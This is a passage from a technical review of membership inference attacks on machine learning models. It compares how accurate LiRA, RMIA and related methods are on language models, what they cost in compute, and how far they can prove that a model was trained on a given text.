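RMIA and InfoRMIA have almost the same AUC with the larger population, so InfoRMIA's gain at low FPRs comes from breaking ties rather than from new evidence. LiRA performs poorly with few reference models. With only one, it identified 3.6% of members at a 1% FPR, compared with 23.0% for InfoRMIA.

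InfoRMIA still needs a competent reference model that did not train on the members. No such model exists for Pythia, so Tao and Shokri used the 160-million-parameter Pythia model after one training step as the reference. They applied the formula to each token separately, with the rest of the vocabulary as the population. The AUC on MIMIR was between 0.476 and 0.531 for every source except GitHub code. A model that has taken one training step predicts all text badly, so it provides hardly any calibration. Subtracting its loss from the target's left the AUC within 0.004 of the LOSS attack's on every source.

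### LiRA on models from 10 million to one billion parameters

Hayes and colleagues trained the kind of reference models that the attacks on Pythia lacked. They drew pools of web pages from C4 and trained every target and reference model on a random half of a pool. Members and non-members therefore came from the same distribution, and the reference models matched the target in size, training procedure and kind of data. The largest training sets had about 50 million texts, compared with fewer than 100,000 in earlier studies of this type.

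Each model in the main experiment was trained for one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter, following the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 estimate of how much data makes the best use of a given amount of computing. LiRA used 128 reference models, and a typical text was in the training data of half of them (IN models) but not the other half (OUT models).

| Parameters | Training tokens (approximate) | AUC of LiRA |
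|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.2 billion | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 0.9 billion | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 2.8 billion | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 6 billion | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 10 billion | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 12 billion | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 20 billion | 0.553 |

Both explanations are partly right. LiRA beat random guessing at every model size, so single-pass pre-training leaves a trace that good reference models can detect. But no AUC reached 0.7, even though the attacker knew the training recipe, had data from the same source as the training set and could train 128 reference models. In the best case, a random member still ranked below a random non-member about 30% of the time.

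The AUC does not rise or fall steadily with model size, and Hayes and colleagues have no firm explanation. They suggest that small differences between training runs may matter, and that another scaling law might give a smoother curve. Their other results make the first suggestion plausible. In a separate experiment, a 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.573 after one pass over the same amount of data, compared with 0.678 in the table. Hayes and colleagues attribute this gap to a different learning rate and to variation between runs. The gap of 0.105 is nearly as large as the drop between the models with 302 and 489 million parameters, so the ranking of sizes by AUC is weak evidence about the effect of size.

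More reference models would not have helped much. For the 140-million-parameter model, going from one IN reference to eight raised the AUC by 13.3%, from roughly 0.56 to 0.63, and going from eight to 64 raised it by 7.6%, to 0.678. Doubling from 128 IN references to 256 added only 0.2%. At that point, the overlap between the IN and OUT losses limits the attack, and extra models only make the estimates of the two distributions more precise.

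LiRA and RMIA changed places as the number grew. LiRA was ahead with one or two IN references. With four, RMIA was ahead by 0.643 to 0.594. The two were about level at 16, and at 64 LiRA led by 0.678 to 0.658, after RMIA had stopped improving. The crossover at 16 IN references, or 32 in all, roughly agrees with the range of 32 to 64 models that Brännvall found on images and tables. The reason is probably the same. With few models, LiRA's estimates of the spread are too noisy to be useful, while with many they contain information that RMIA's average discards. (LiRA's lead with one or two references is harder to explain, and Tao and Shokri found the reverse with one reference on fine-tuned models.)

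The ranking also changes without IN models. On a 10-million-parameter model, with an average of 64 OUT references per text, offline RMIA beat offline LiRA on both AUC and TPR at low FPRs. RMIA is therefore the better choice for an attacker who cannot train on the candidates, even with many references.

### Repetition, corpus size and order

Hayes and colleagues got AUCs above 0.7 only when they departed from normal pre-training, most effectively by training on the same data more than once. The AUC was 0.620 on a 44-million-parameter model trained for one pass over its whole dataset, and 0.744 when the model instead made two passes over half the dataset, processing the same number of tokens. On a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes. On a much smaller dataset of about 500,000 texts, it rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after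 three, and was close to 1 by the thirteenth. Small datasets and repeated passes are typical of fine-tuning, where attacks that need less compute also do well.

Extra training passes helped the attack less at low FPRs. After its second pass, the 44-million-parameter model was slightly harder to attack at very low FPRs than after its first, although the attack's AUC was much higher. Hayes and colleagues again suspect random differences between runs.

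Removing near-duplicate pages from C4 barely changed the AUC, which was 0.683 with them and 0.680 without. However, deduplication removed only about 4% of the corpus, so the result is weak evidence about pages that recur hundreds of times.

Training set size had a less obvious effect. With one pass and 140 million parameters, the AUC was highest, at 0.753, for about a million texts, and below 0.7 for both very small sets and ten million texts. The AUC would be expected to fall for large sets if each text matters less in a larger corpus. A set of 50,000 texts has only about 20 million tokens, which is probably too little training for the model to learn to predict text at all. Duan and colleagues similarly found that all the attacks were near chance on the earliest Pythia checkpoints.

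When Hayes and colleagues instead fixed the training set at 8.3 million texts and varied the model, the TPR rose steadily with parameter count, since a larger model has more room to store details of the same texts. Similarly, the larger Pythia models, all trained on the same corpus, were slightly easier to attack. The results in the table are irregular because parameters and data increased together. The added capacity raises the TPR, while the added data dilutes each text's influence and lowers it.

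LiRA's results also depend on when the model saw a text during training. For each member, Hayes and colleagues calculated how strongly LiRA's curves favoured membership, on a scale where 0.5 is undecided. The average was close to 0.5 for texts from most of the run, but it rose for texts from the last batches, which the model had less time to forget. Texts in the same batch could still differ by more than 0.15. The members that LiRA identified most confidently also tended to be longer and to contain more unusual words.

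A text can be detectable as a member without being memorised in the ordinary sense. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores under the 140-million-parameter model, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. The highest probability was about 0.7%, and for most texts it was below $10^{-43}$. LiRA can detect a drop in loss that is much too small to make the model reproduce the text. If a model does not reproduce a text, an auditor therefore cannot conclude that the text's membership is undetectable.

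Of those 1,000 texts, 713 were members, so more than a quarter of the attack's most confident predictions of membership were wrong. Half of the candidates in this test were members. If only 1% were, as for the publisher in the earlier example, the same true and false positive rates would make about one in 40 of these predictions correct.

### Retraining the target 127 times

An AUC summarizes an attack's performance over many texts, but a patient or a publisher asks about one text. To measure how much the verdict on a single text depends on chance, Hayes and colleagues trained 127 target models, each with 302 million parameters, on the same 524,288 texts. The models differed in the random seed, which sets the order of the batches. All the attacks used the same 128 reference models. Hayes and colleagues set each target's threshold on its own non-members so that the FPR was the same for every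 target.

They then counted how often two of these targets led to different verdicts on the same text. If the attack flags a text for a share $\theta$ of all such targets, the chance that two of them disagree is

$$\text{flip rate}=2\theta(1-\theta)$$

The flip rate is zero if the verdict never changes and 0.5 if half of the targets lead to a flag. For $B$ targets, of which $B_1$ lead to a flag and $B_0$ do not, the estimate is $2B_0B_1/(B(B-1))$. A verdict counts as a coin flip if a standard statistical test cannot distinguish the targets' votes from tosses of a fair coin. With 127 targets, that means 52 to 75 votes for membership, or a flip rate of at least 0.487.

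The AUC averaged 0.752 and varied little between targets, with a standard deviation of 0.007. It was higher than in the main experiment because the training set was about 30 times smaller than the scaling law recommends for a model of this size. The verdicts on individual texts varied much more between targets.

| FPR | Average TPR | Members with coin-flip verdicts | Non-members with coin-flip verdicts |
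|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| 1% | 18.1% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| 2% | 23.5% | 18.4% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.6% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, only 2.4% of members have coin-flip verdicts, but the attack flags each of them for about half of the targets, so they supply about 1.2 of the 7.3 percentage points in the TPR. Hayes and colleagues report that these members make up 15.4% of the true positives. Including all members with a flip rate of at least 0.4, which the attack flags for between 28% and 72% of the targets, raises the share to 42.2%. The researchers also looked for a typical member that LiRA identified clearly and consistently at an FPR of 1%, allowing a flip rate of up to 0.2. They found one for a model with 140 million parameters but none for the larger model.

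Training order partly explains why the attack's decisions on members vary between target models. A different seed puts the same text early in one run and late in another, and the model forgets more of what it trained on early. For many members, the IN and OUT distributions also overlap so much that a small change in the loss moves the score across the threshold. The threshold varies between targets too, because the attacker sets it using non-members' scores. This keeps decisions on non-members stable, but not those on members.

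A flag from LiRA can be strong evidence of membership even when the verdict is a coin flip across models, so Hayes and colleagues go too far in concluding that a coin-flip verdict, even when correct, is not reliable evidence. Suppose LiRA flags a text for half of the models that trained on it and for 0.1% of the models that did not. A flag then favours membership by 500 to 1. The attack misses this member half the time, but that low sensitivity does not make a flag less reliable. The experiment cannot show the false alarm rate for that particular text, because all 127 targets trained on the same texts and so none left out a member. The average over all non-members was 0.1% by design, but some texts may have a much higher rate than others.

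The instability matters more when the attack does not flag a record. An auditor who tests one model and finds a patient's record unflagged has learned little about its exposure, because the same training run with another seed might have left it detectable. Two auditors who each tested a model trained with a different seed would also list noticeably different records as vulnerable.

### LiRA on classifiers that do not overfit

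The precision of LiRA's accusations depends on how the attacker sets the threshold and how common members are among the candidates, and laboratory tests usually make both easy for the attacker. The March 2026 re-examination, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, changed both conditions and trained its models as a careful developer would. It used 256 models for each setting, with each serving as the target in turn. The attacker could not see the target's scores on labelled data, so it used the median of the thresholds that worked for the other models.

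The next table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for a threshold meant to give an FPR of 0.1%. The second row adds standard measures against overfitting, such as dropout and more varied data augmentation. The third also starts from a model pretrained on ImageNet. The loss ratio is the average loss on new images divided by the average loss on training images.

| Training of the classifier | Loss ratio | TPR | Correct flags if 10% are members | Correct flags if 1% are members |
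|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA tests | 71 | 10.2% | 92% | 51% |
| With measures against overfitting | 1.9 | 2.8% | 73% | 22% |
| The same, from a pre-trained model | 1.4 | 0.6% | 37% | 5% |

The measures did not reduce the classifier's accuracy on new images, which was 93.6% in the first row, 94.1% in the second and 97.0% in the third. Precision falls from 92% to 51% within the first row because any attack, including LiRA, is less precise when members are rarer. The new finding is that precision also falls from row to row, because the gap between the losses of members and non-members gets smaller.

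Part of the damage comes from how the threshold is set. At a much stricter setting, with an intended FPR of 0.001%, thresholds taken from the target's own scores produced no false alarms, so every flag was correct. With thresholds from the attacker's models, the actual FPR on the better-trained classifiers averaged 0.033%, 33 times the intended rate, and varied widely between targets. If 1% of candidates were members, about 67% of those flags were correct. Earlier evaluations that set the threshold on the target's own data did not reveal this error.

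The study also repeated the procedure 12 times with different seeds, so that the references varied as well as the targets. It counted an image as vulnerable in a run if the attack correctly flagged it for at least one of the models that had trained on it. Across the 12 runs, 4,833 images were vulnerable at least once, but only 367 were vulnerable every time. Ranking images by the gap between their IN and OUT scores was more consistent, with a correlation of about 0.83 between runs. With a cutoff that put a similar number of images, 368, on all 12 lists, the lists together contained only 2,280 images. LiRA therefore seems better suited to helping a developer find the records that are most exposed in general than to deciding whether a given model trained on a given record.

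These were classifiers of images and shopping records. Across 41 training set-ups, LiRA did better the higher the loss ratio was, and it was much weaker where the ratio was below 2. The study warns that large generative models may behave differently, but one would expect the same pattern in language models. A language model trained for one pass over its data has a ratio close to 1, and even the LLaMA model that Fu and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikipedia text had a ratio of only 1.03. The ratio is only a rough guide for language models, because their loss on any text includes a lot of uncertainty that training can't remove.

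### From one billion parameters to larger models

Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve in the same setting. This holds for attacks that use the same evidence, the average loss, with fewer or worse references, but it is not a mathematical limit. The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees the best test only when the attacker uses everything about the model, and LiRA reduces the model to one number per text. This can discard a lot of useful evidence. On fine-tuned GPT-2 models, EZ-MIA, which scores individual tokens, did much better than a comparison of average losses under the same two models. Applying a token-level score to the 128 references might beat 0.7 on pre-trained models too, though a single training pass leaves a much fainter trace.

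Adding parameters while keeping the data fixed made the attack stronger, and adding data beyond a certain size while keeping the parameters fixed made it weaker. When both grew together, the three largest models had AUCs of 0.547, 0.654 and 0.553, which don't support extrapolating to a model with 100 billion parameters. The attack's strength on a larger model therefore depends on how much data the developer uses for each parameter. Hayes and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter. The largest OLMo 2 model trained on about six trillion tokens, or nearly 190 for each of its 32 billion parameters, and the smallest trained on about 4,000 per parameter. If more data weakens the attack at that scale as it did for the 140-million-parameter models, a typical web page in such a corpus should be harder to detect than the table of AUCs suggests.

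The bound also applies only to a typical page that the model processed once. Popular passages recur across the web, and developers' duplicate filters miss copies surrounded by different text. Training on a passage that appears on 50 pages is closer to training on it for 50 passes than for one, and LiRA's AUC rose quickly with the number of passes. LiRA could therefore easily detect a much-quoted news article or a famous novel in a model where it is close to guessing on the average text.

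## What calibration costs in computing and data

Training reference models for calibration takes a fixed amount of computation, however many texts the attacker wants to test, but the computation needed to run the texts through the models grows with the number of texts. A single run of a text through a model, called a forward pass, gives the probabilities of all the text's tokens, so the LOSS attack needs one pass per text.

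The table gives both costs for the main methods, at the settings their developers or later testers used.

| Method | Models to train | Forward passes per text | Extra data | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOSS attack | None | 1 | None | Token probabilities |
| Loss divided by zlib size | None | 1 | None | Token probabilities |
| Token frequencies (DC-PDD) | None | 1 | Public corpus for counting tokens | Token probabilities |
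| Raised temperature (ACMIA) | None | 1 or 2 | None | Token probabilities at two temperatures |
| Ready-made reference model | None | 2 | None | Token probabilities from both models |
| Five scrambled copies (PAC) | None | 6 | None | Token probabilities |
| Ten noisy neighbours | None | 11 | None | Embedding layer |
| 100 BERT neighbours | None | 101 | None | Token probabilities |
| Target after further training | 1, continued from the target | 2 | New text like the training data | Weights |
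| Self-prompted reference with altered copies | 1, by fine-tuning | About 42 | Short public texts as prompts | Token probabilities; base model to fine-tune |
| Attack on distilled students (Leaky) | 8, by distillation | 72, after sampling 8 answers | Records like the training data | Token probabilities; base model and teacher |
| RMIA | 1 to 4 | 2 to 5 | Text like the training data; population texts | Token probabilities; training recipe |
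| LiRA | 128 | 129 | Pool of text like the training data, including the candidates | Token probabilities; training recipe |

The counts of 42 and 101 come from Ilić and colleagues. Every method also needs some known non-members to set its threshold, and several need labelled texts to tune their settings. A ready-made reference model spares the attacker the cost of training one, which someone else has already paid.

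The cost of an attack also matters legally, because European data protection law judges the risk of disclosure by the means someone is reasonably likely to use, including their cost and the time they take. On that basis, *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* calls an attack disproportionate if it costs as much as training the target. It rates an attack's cost as low if it trains no extra models, moderate if it trains one and high if it trains two or more. Up to 100 queries per text also count as low, so an attack that queries a text and 100 neighbours exceeds that limit by one. The review covers classifiers, which take little computing to train, and its rule is much harder to satisfy for language models.

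### Ten thousand candidate texts

Suppose a publisher wants to test 10,000 articles of 512 tokens each. The LOSS attack takes 10,000 forward passes. Calibrating it with a ready-made reference model brings the total to 20,000, and calibrating it with 100 neighbours per article instead brings the total to 1,010,000.

The running time depends heavily on the software. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that running 10,000 texts of this length through a target and a reference model, each with 2.8 billion parameters, took about two hours on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor (GPU). That is about an hour per model.

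A calculation gives a much lower figure. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, assume that a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. They also assume that an A100 achieves 40% of its top speed, or about 125 trillion operations per second. One pass over the publisher's 5.12 million tokens should then take

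$$\frac{2\times 2.8\times10^{9}\times 5.12\times10^{6}}{1.25\times10^{14}}\approx 230\text{ seconds}$$

The next table applies both speeds to the publisher's 10,000 articles. It leaves out training models and generating altered copies.

| Method | Passes over the 10,000 texts | Time at the reported speed | Time at the calculated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOSS attack | 1 | 1 hour | 4 minutes |
| Ready-made reference model | 2 | 2 hours | 8 minutes |
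| Five scrambled copies | 6 | 6 hours | 23 minutes |
| Self-prompted reference with altered copies | 42 | 42 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 100 neighbours | 101 | 4.2 days | 6.4 hours |
| LiRA with 128 references | 129 | 5.4 days | 8.2 hours |

Even the slowest of these is affordable for a publisher that can rent a GPU. A model 100 times as large would take about 100 times longer, and 100 neighbours per article would take almost a month at the calculated speed. If the target is behind a commercial interface, a million requests cost money and may attract the provider's attention.

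Better software accounts for part of the gap between the two speeds. *Fast-MIA* (Takahashi and Ishihara, 2026) presents a library that runs many texts through the model at once. On the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, one pass over a benchmark of short texts took 12 seconds, compared with 57 seconds for a standard implementation. The library also stores the token probabilities, because most attacks start from the same ones. Running eight attacks together took 10 passes instead of 17. The total time fell from nearly 18 minutes to just under four, and the attacks' accuracy hardly changed.

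Attacks that make the model write text are much slower, because it must produce one token at a time. SaMIA, an attack in the library that can be used without access to token probabilities, has the model continue the text five times and measures how similar the continuations are to the original. This took more than two hours on the same benchmark, about 600 times as long as the LOSS attack, and 40 hours with the standard implementation.

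Creating altered copies also takes time. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that neighbourhood attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model took more than eight hours, and attributes this to generating new text samples.

### The training bill

Training takes more computation than querying because it also involves computing how to change the model's weights. Dodd and colleagues estimate that training takes six operations per parameter per token, three times as many as a forward pass. They applied this estimate to LiRA with 127 reference models, each trained for one pass over 524,288 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 0.54 billion tokens each, which is very little for a language model. They estimated that training all 127 would take 9 GPU-hours for a 10-million-parameter GPT-2 and 932 GPU-hours for one with 1,018 million parameters. They calculated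 these figures rather than measuring them because they had no training logs.

For the largest model, the calculation has three steps:

1. One reference model takes $6\times1.018\times10^{9}\times0.537\times10^{9}$ operations, or about $3.3\times10^{18}$.
2. At 125 trillion operations per second, that takes about 26,000 seconds, or 7.3 hours.
3. Training 127 such models takes about 930 GPU-hours.

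That figure leaves out the queries. One pass over the pool's million or so texts takes 4.9 GPU-hours, so running them all through the target and 127 references adds about 630. Testing the same texts with 100 neighbours each would take about 500 GPU-hours, roughly a third of LiRA's total. Neighbours therefore save only a moderate amount of compute for someone auditing a small model's entire training set. They save far more when the attacker tests a few texts against a large model, because LiRA's training compute is the same for one text as for a million.

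The other figures in the next table are extrapolations, which assume that computation grows in proportion to parameters and to training tokens, as the formula implies. The second row keeps the same model but uses the 20.4 billion tokens on which Hayes and colleagues trained theirs, 38 times as many as in the first row. The third row uses the largest OLMo 2 model, which is smaller than many current models but has a published size and corpus. It has about 31 times as many parameters as the model in the first row and about 11,000 times as many training tokens.

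| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | One model | 127 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 in Dodd and colleagues' estimate | 1.018 billion | 0.54 billion | 7.3 GPU-hours | 930 GPU-hours |
| The same model with a full-sized corpus | 1.018 billion | 20.4 billion | 280 GPU-hours | 35,000 GPU-hours |
| Largest OLMo 2 model | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 2.6 million GPU-hours | 330 million GPU-hours |

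The computation in the second row would take about four years on one A100. The true figure for Hayes and colleagues' training method could be higher, because they padded each text to 1,024 tokens but counted only the real tokens, about 400 per text on average. Dodd and colleagues counted all 1,024. Scaling by the number of texts instead gives about 90,000 GPU-hours, if padding uses as much computing as real tokens.

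A cluster of 10,000 A100s would need about 11 days to train one reference for OLMo 2 and 3.7 years to train 127. Newer processors would speed up the training of both the references and the target. A matched reference takes about as much computing as the target, so LiRA with 127 references takes about 127 times as much as the developer's final training run.

Training four reference models for RMIA would still take about four times as much compute as training the target. Even a single matched reference takes enough compute for the critical review to call the attack disproportionate. Using fewer reference models also makes LiRA less effective. Dodd and colleagues cite results on CIFAR-10 in which it caught 2.83% of members at an FPR of 0.01% with 254 references, but only 0.76% with four.

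### Text that outsiders do not have

LiRA assumes that the attacker can draw text from the same distribution as the target's training data. Carlini and colleagues include this access in the game they use to define membership inference. The assumption holds in a laboratory, where the researchers collected the data pool themselves. For a commercial model, an outsider seldom knows which sources the developer used, in what proportions or with which filters, and more money would not solve this problem.

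The official cut-off date for data collection is not a reliable guide either. Some sources may have been collected long before it, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include some text from after it.

An outsider who knew the full recipe would still need enough text to train the reference models. Each one trains on half of LiRA's pool, so the pool must be twice as large as the target's training set, or about 12 trillion tokens for the largest OLMo 2 model. The C4 collection used by Hayes and colleagues has about 365 million texts, or some 146 billion tokens at their average length. Had they used all of it, each reference model could have trained on only 73 billion tokens, enough for about 3.6 billion parameters by the scaling law they followed. Anyone who gathers trillions of tokens will also gather many of the target's own training texts.

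The developer has the corpus and the recipe, so its main obstacle is the amount of computing LiRA requires. That makes it more practical as an internal test on small models than as a tool for outsiders.

### Why a false positive rate needs other models

An outsider with a cheap, well-calibrated score still has to show how often it would accuse a developer wrongly. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that this is impossible for a large commercial model. In their account, the relevant false positive rate belongs to the text in question:

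$$\text{FPR}(x)=\Pr_{f\,\sim\,\text{Train}(D\setminus\{x\})}\big[\text{the attack flags } x \text{ under } f\,\big]$$

Here $D$ is the developer's training data, and $f$ is a model the developer might have produced from $D$ without the text $x$. Estimating this probability requires a set of models trained without $x$, but an outsider has only the one model the developer released.

The usual substitute is to test many known non-members on the released model and count how often the attack flags them. This can give the wrong false positive rate (FPR) for a particular text $x$, as an example from Zhang and colleagues shows. Suppose models trained without $x$ have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 otherwise, and always have a loss of 1 on every other non-member. An attack that flags losses below 0.5 never flags the other non-members, so its estimated FPR is zero, but its true FPR on $x$ is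 50%. LiRA would detect the problem, because about half of its OUT models would have a loss of 0 on $x$. A single reference model would have a loss of 1 on $x$ half the time, and the problem would then go undetected.

Choosing non-members more carefully does not remove the difficulty. One proposal compares texts from just before the cut-off date with similar texts from just after it. This can make the two groups hard to tell apart, but the method covers only texts published in that short period. Many of the texts from before the cut-off may not be members if the developer collected that source earlier. The texts a model is most likely to have memorised are also usually older, since other sites have had more time to copy them.

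Another proposal compares a published text with unpublished drafts. Drafts are usually less polished than the final version, and publishing a text also changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose the name Harry Potter at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained without any passage from the books would still predict the published text better than a version about Leo Osborne, because its training data would include reviews, news stories and fan pages about Harry Potter.

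Zhang and colleagues still accept membership inference for testing privacy defences and auditing training methods, since researchers there control the data and can train models without a given record. They also accept it as a filter in data extraction, where people check the results afterwards. Hayes and colleagues, who did train such models, likewise call setting the false positive rate in practice an unresolved problem that depends on cooperation between developers and data owners.

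The argument is strongest against claims to have proved membership. An investigator can use an imperfect ranking to decide which of 10,000 articles deserve closer study, but cannot calculate the chance of a false accusation from it.

### Tests with a known error rate

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence, and the first avoids retraining by having the publisher make a random choice before the text goes online. For example, a news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article. Later it computes the target's loss on the real number and on alternatives that it could have drawn, and ranks them from lowest loss to highest. If $\mathcal X$ is the set of possible numbers and the publisher claims membership when the real one ranks in the top $k$, then

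$$\text{FPR}\le\frac{k}{|\mathcal X|}$$

For any model, at most $k$ of the numbers can rank in its top $k$. If the model did not train on the article, the publisher's random choice was independent of the model, so the chance that the publisher picked one of those numbers is at most $k/|\mathcal X|$. The publisher needs no reference models and no knowledge of the corpus.

Researchers call such a planted string a canary. Comparing its loss with the losses of randomly drawn alternatives is a form of difficulty calibration in which the alternatives act as neighbours. The random draw guarantees that the alternatives were as likely as the original, which the neighbourhood attack has to assume. A test that reports membership only when the real number ranks first among itself and 999 random alternatives has an FPR of at most 0.1% and takes 1,000 forward passes.

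The canary must not influence anything else on the web, so Zhang and colleagues suggest meaningless text that readers will not notice, such as a string hidden in a page's code. But developers may strip hidden code before training, so a negative result would be weak evidence that the visible article was not used.

The second kind of evidence is a watermark, a pattern that the publisher spreads through its text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and the publisher's text uses slightly more green words than chance would produce. A model trained on enough of this text will also prefer green words. One passage that Zhang and colleagues cite had 28 green tokens where chance would give about nine, and the probability of this happening by chance is about $7\times10^{-14}$. They report that the method can detect training with high confidence when as little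 as 5% of the training text is watermarked. That share is realistic for fine-tuning data, but 5% of a six-trillion-token corpus is 300 billion tokens, far more than a publisher has.

The third is extraction, in which the model reproduces a long passage of the text. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a ranking too, where the real passage ranks above all other plausible continuations of a prompt. If those continuations are about equally likely beforehand, the FPR is at most roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of continuations. Nobody can count the continuations exactly, but a passage of 50 unpredictable tokens has so many alternatives that a chance match is extremely unlikely, provided the prompt does not contain the answer. Researchers who followed these precautions reported no evidence of false positives.

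Extraction is the only one of the three that works for texts already published without a canary or a watermark, but it misses most members, even those that LiRA detected most confidently in Hayes and colleagues' experiments.

### Estimating exposure without reference models

A developer who already knows the members has a different question, which is how many of them an attacker could identify. Dodd and colleagues estimate LiRA's TPR from the target's own losses. They start from the logarithm of LiRA's ratio, which splits into two parts:

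$$\log\Lambda(x)=\underbrace{\log\frac{\sigma_{\text{OUT}}}{\sigma_{\text{IN}}}}_{\text{variance-ratio term}}+\underbrace{\frac{(L-\mu_{\text{OUT}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{OUT}}^2}-\frac{(L-\mu_{\text{IN}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{IN}}^2}}_{\text{mean-shift term}}$$

The derivation is for Gaussian process regression, a statistical method simple enough for exact formulas, but the same algebra applies to the normal curves that LiRA fits to losses. The variance-ratio term is large when training on a text makes its loss much more stable from run to run. The mean-shift term depends on how far the loss has moved from the OUT average towards the IN average.

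For the harmonium letter with a loss of 3.4, the IN and OUT distributions in the earlier example give a variance-ratio term of 0.29 and a mean-shift term of 2.90. Their sum, 3.19, is the logarithm of the earlier ratio of 24, so almost all the evidence comes from the mean shift.

Image classifiers often have a large variance-ratio term. Classifiers trained without an unusual image may get it badly wrong in one run and right in another, while those trained on it nearly always get it right. For the five GPT-2 models in the study, the variances of the IN and OUT losses were almost equal, so this term nearly vanished. Dodd and colleagues suggest two reasons. Large corpora contain many near-copies, so the rest of the corpus largely determines how the model behaves on any one text. The loss is also an average over many tokens, most of which carry no information about membership.

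When only the shift remains, the LOSS attack detects the same shift as LiRA, but less clearly. Suppose that training lowers the loss on every member by $\delta$. The loss on one text varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma_w$, and difficulty varies between texts with standard deviation $\sigma_b$. Then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{LOSS}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2(\sigma_w^2+\sigma_b^2)}}\right),\qquad \text{TPR}_{\text{LiRA}}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma_w}-3.09\right)$$

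where 3.09 is the value for an FPR of 0.1%. LiRA removes the differences in difficulty, so $\sigma_b$ appears only in the first formula. With invented values of 0.02 for $\delta$, 0.1 for $\sigma_w$ and 0.59 for $\sigma_b$, the LOSS attack has an AUC of 0.509 and LiRA a TPR of 0.19%. Doubling $\delta$ raises the AUC to 0.519 and the TPR to 0.36%. A developer who knows how the two are related can therefore read one from the other.

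Dodd and colleagues used LiRA with 127 references to measure the true TPR at an FPR of 0.1% for GPT-2 models with 10 million to 1,018 million parameters. A linear fit to the AUC of the LOSS attack predicted this TPR with a typical error of 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The prediction is useful but not precise. In the retraining experiment by Hayes and colleagues, which used the same number of texts, a 302-million-parameter model had a TPR of 7.3% at that FPR, and the typical error is about a quarter of that. For the largest model, the prediction takes 4.9 GPU-hours, compared with 932 for measuring the TPR with LiRA.

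For image classifiers, a different figure from the LOSS attack works better, namely the share of non-members whose loss is higher than that of 99.9% of members. A developer chooses between the two figures by checking whether the non-members' losses look like a shifted normal curve with the same spread as the members' losses. The mismatch, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at most 0.07 for the GPT-2 models and at least 0.35 for the image classifiers.

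The evidence for language models is limited because they trained on little text. All five GPT-2 models used the same 524,288 texts, or about 0.2 billion real tokens. That is about 20 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, which is normal, but only 0.2 for the largest. A second test used eight Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and had an error of 0.024. However, each model trained on only about 34 million tokens, and the test used RMIA with four references in place of LiRA, which required too much compute. Dodd and colleagues report tests on held-out architectures and datasets for the image classifiers, but not for the five GPT-2 models.

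The line may not hold for a normal pre-training run. If $\sigma_w$ in the invented example were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the AUC would hardly change, but LiRA's TPR would rise from 0.19% to 0.36%. The line is therefore reliable only for models whose losses vary between runs in about the same proportion as in the models used to fit it, and checking this requires running LiRA on a few models.

The method also rates a whole model, not individual texts. Two models with the same score may expose different records, so a patient or publisher cannot learn from the score whether a particular record is exposed. Because the method needs known members and held-out texts from the same source, an outsider cannot use it on a model whose training corpus is undisclosed.

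Some work tries to score individual records with little compute. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) uses quantities such as a record's influence on the trained model to estimate how vulnerable that record is. In one example, this took 15 seconds for one target, compared with 60 hours to train 200 reference models. But the target was a linear model on image features, which is far simpler than a language model.

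### A predictor that uses only the weights

Another 2026 paper, *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, by Richard Preen and Jim Smith, tests whether the weights alone, without any data, can be used to identify which models need a full audit. This would be useful to hospitals and statistical offices, which often keep sensitive records in secure research environments and must check a model before it leaves.

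A network stores its weights in matrices, and each matrix has a set of singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. Preen and Smith used an existing tool, WeightWatcher, to summarise them. One summary is the stable rank:

$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{\max_i s_i^2}$$

where the $s_i$ are the singular values. A matrix with singular values of 3, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates. With values of 3, 3 and 3, the stable rank is 3. A high stable rank suggests spare capacity, which the network might use to memorise.

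The study trained 44 networks on CIFAR-10 and 44 on Volkert, a tabular dataset, and attacked each with LiRA using 64 reference models. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that two measures order the networks identically and −1 means that they order them in reverse. The log alpha norm, another WeightWatcher summary, combines the size of the singular values with how quickly the largest ones tail off.

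| Measure | LiRA's AUC, CIFAR-10 | LiRA's AUC, Volkert | LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR, Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Log alpha norm | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.41 |
| Gap between training and test accuracy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |

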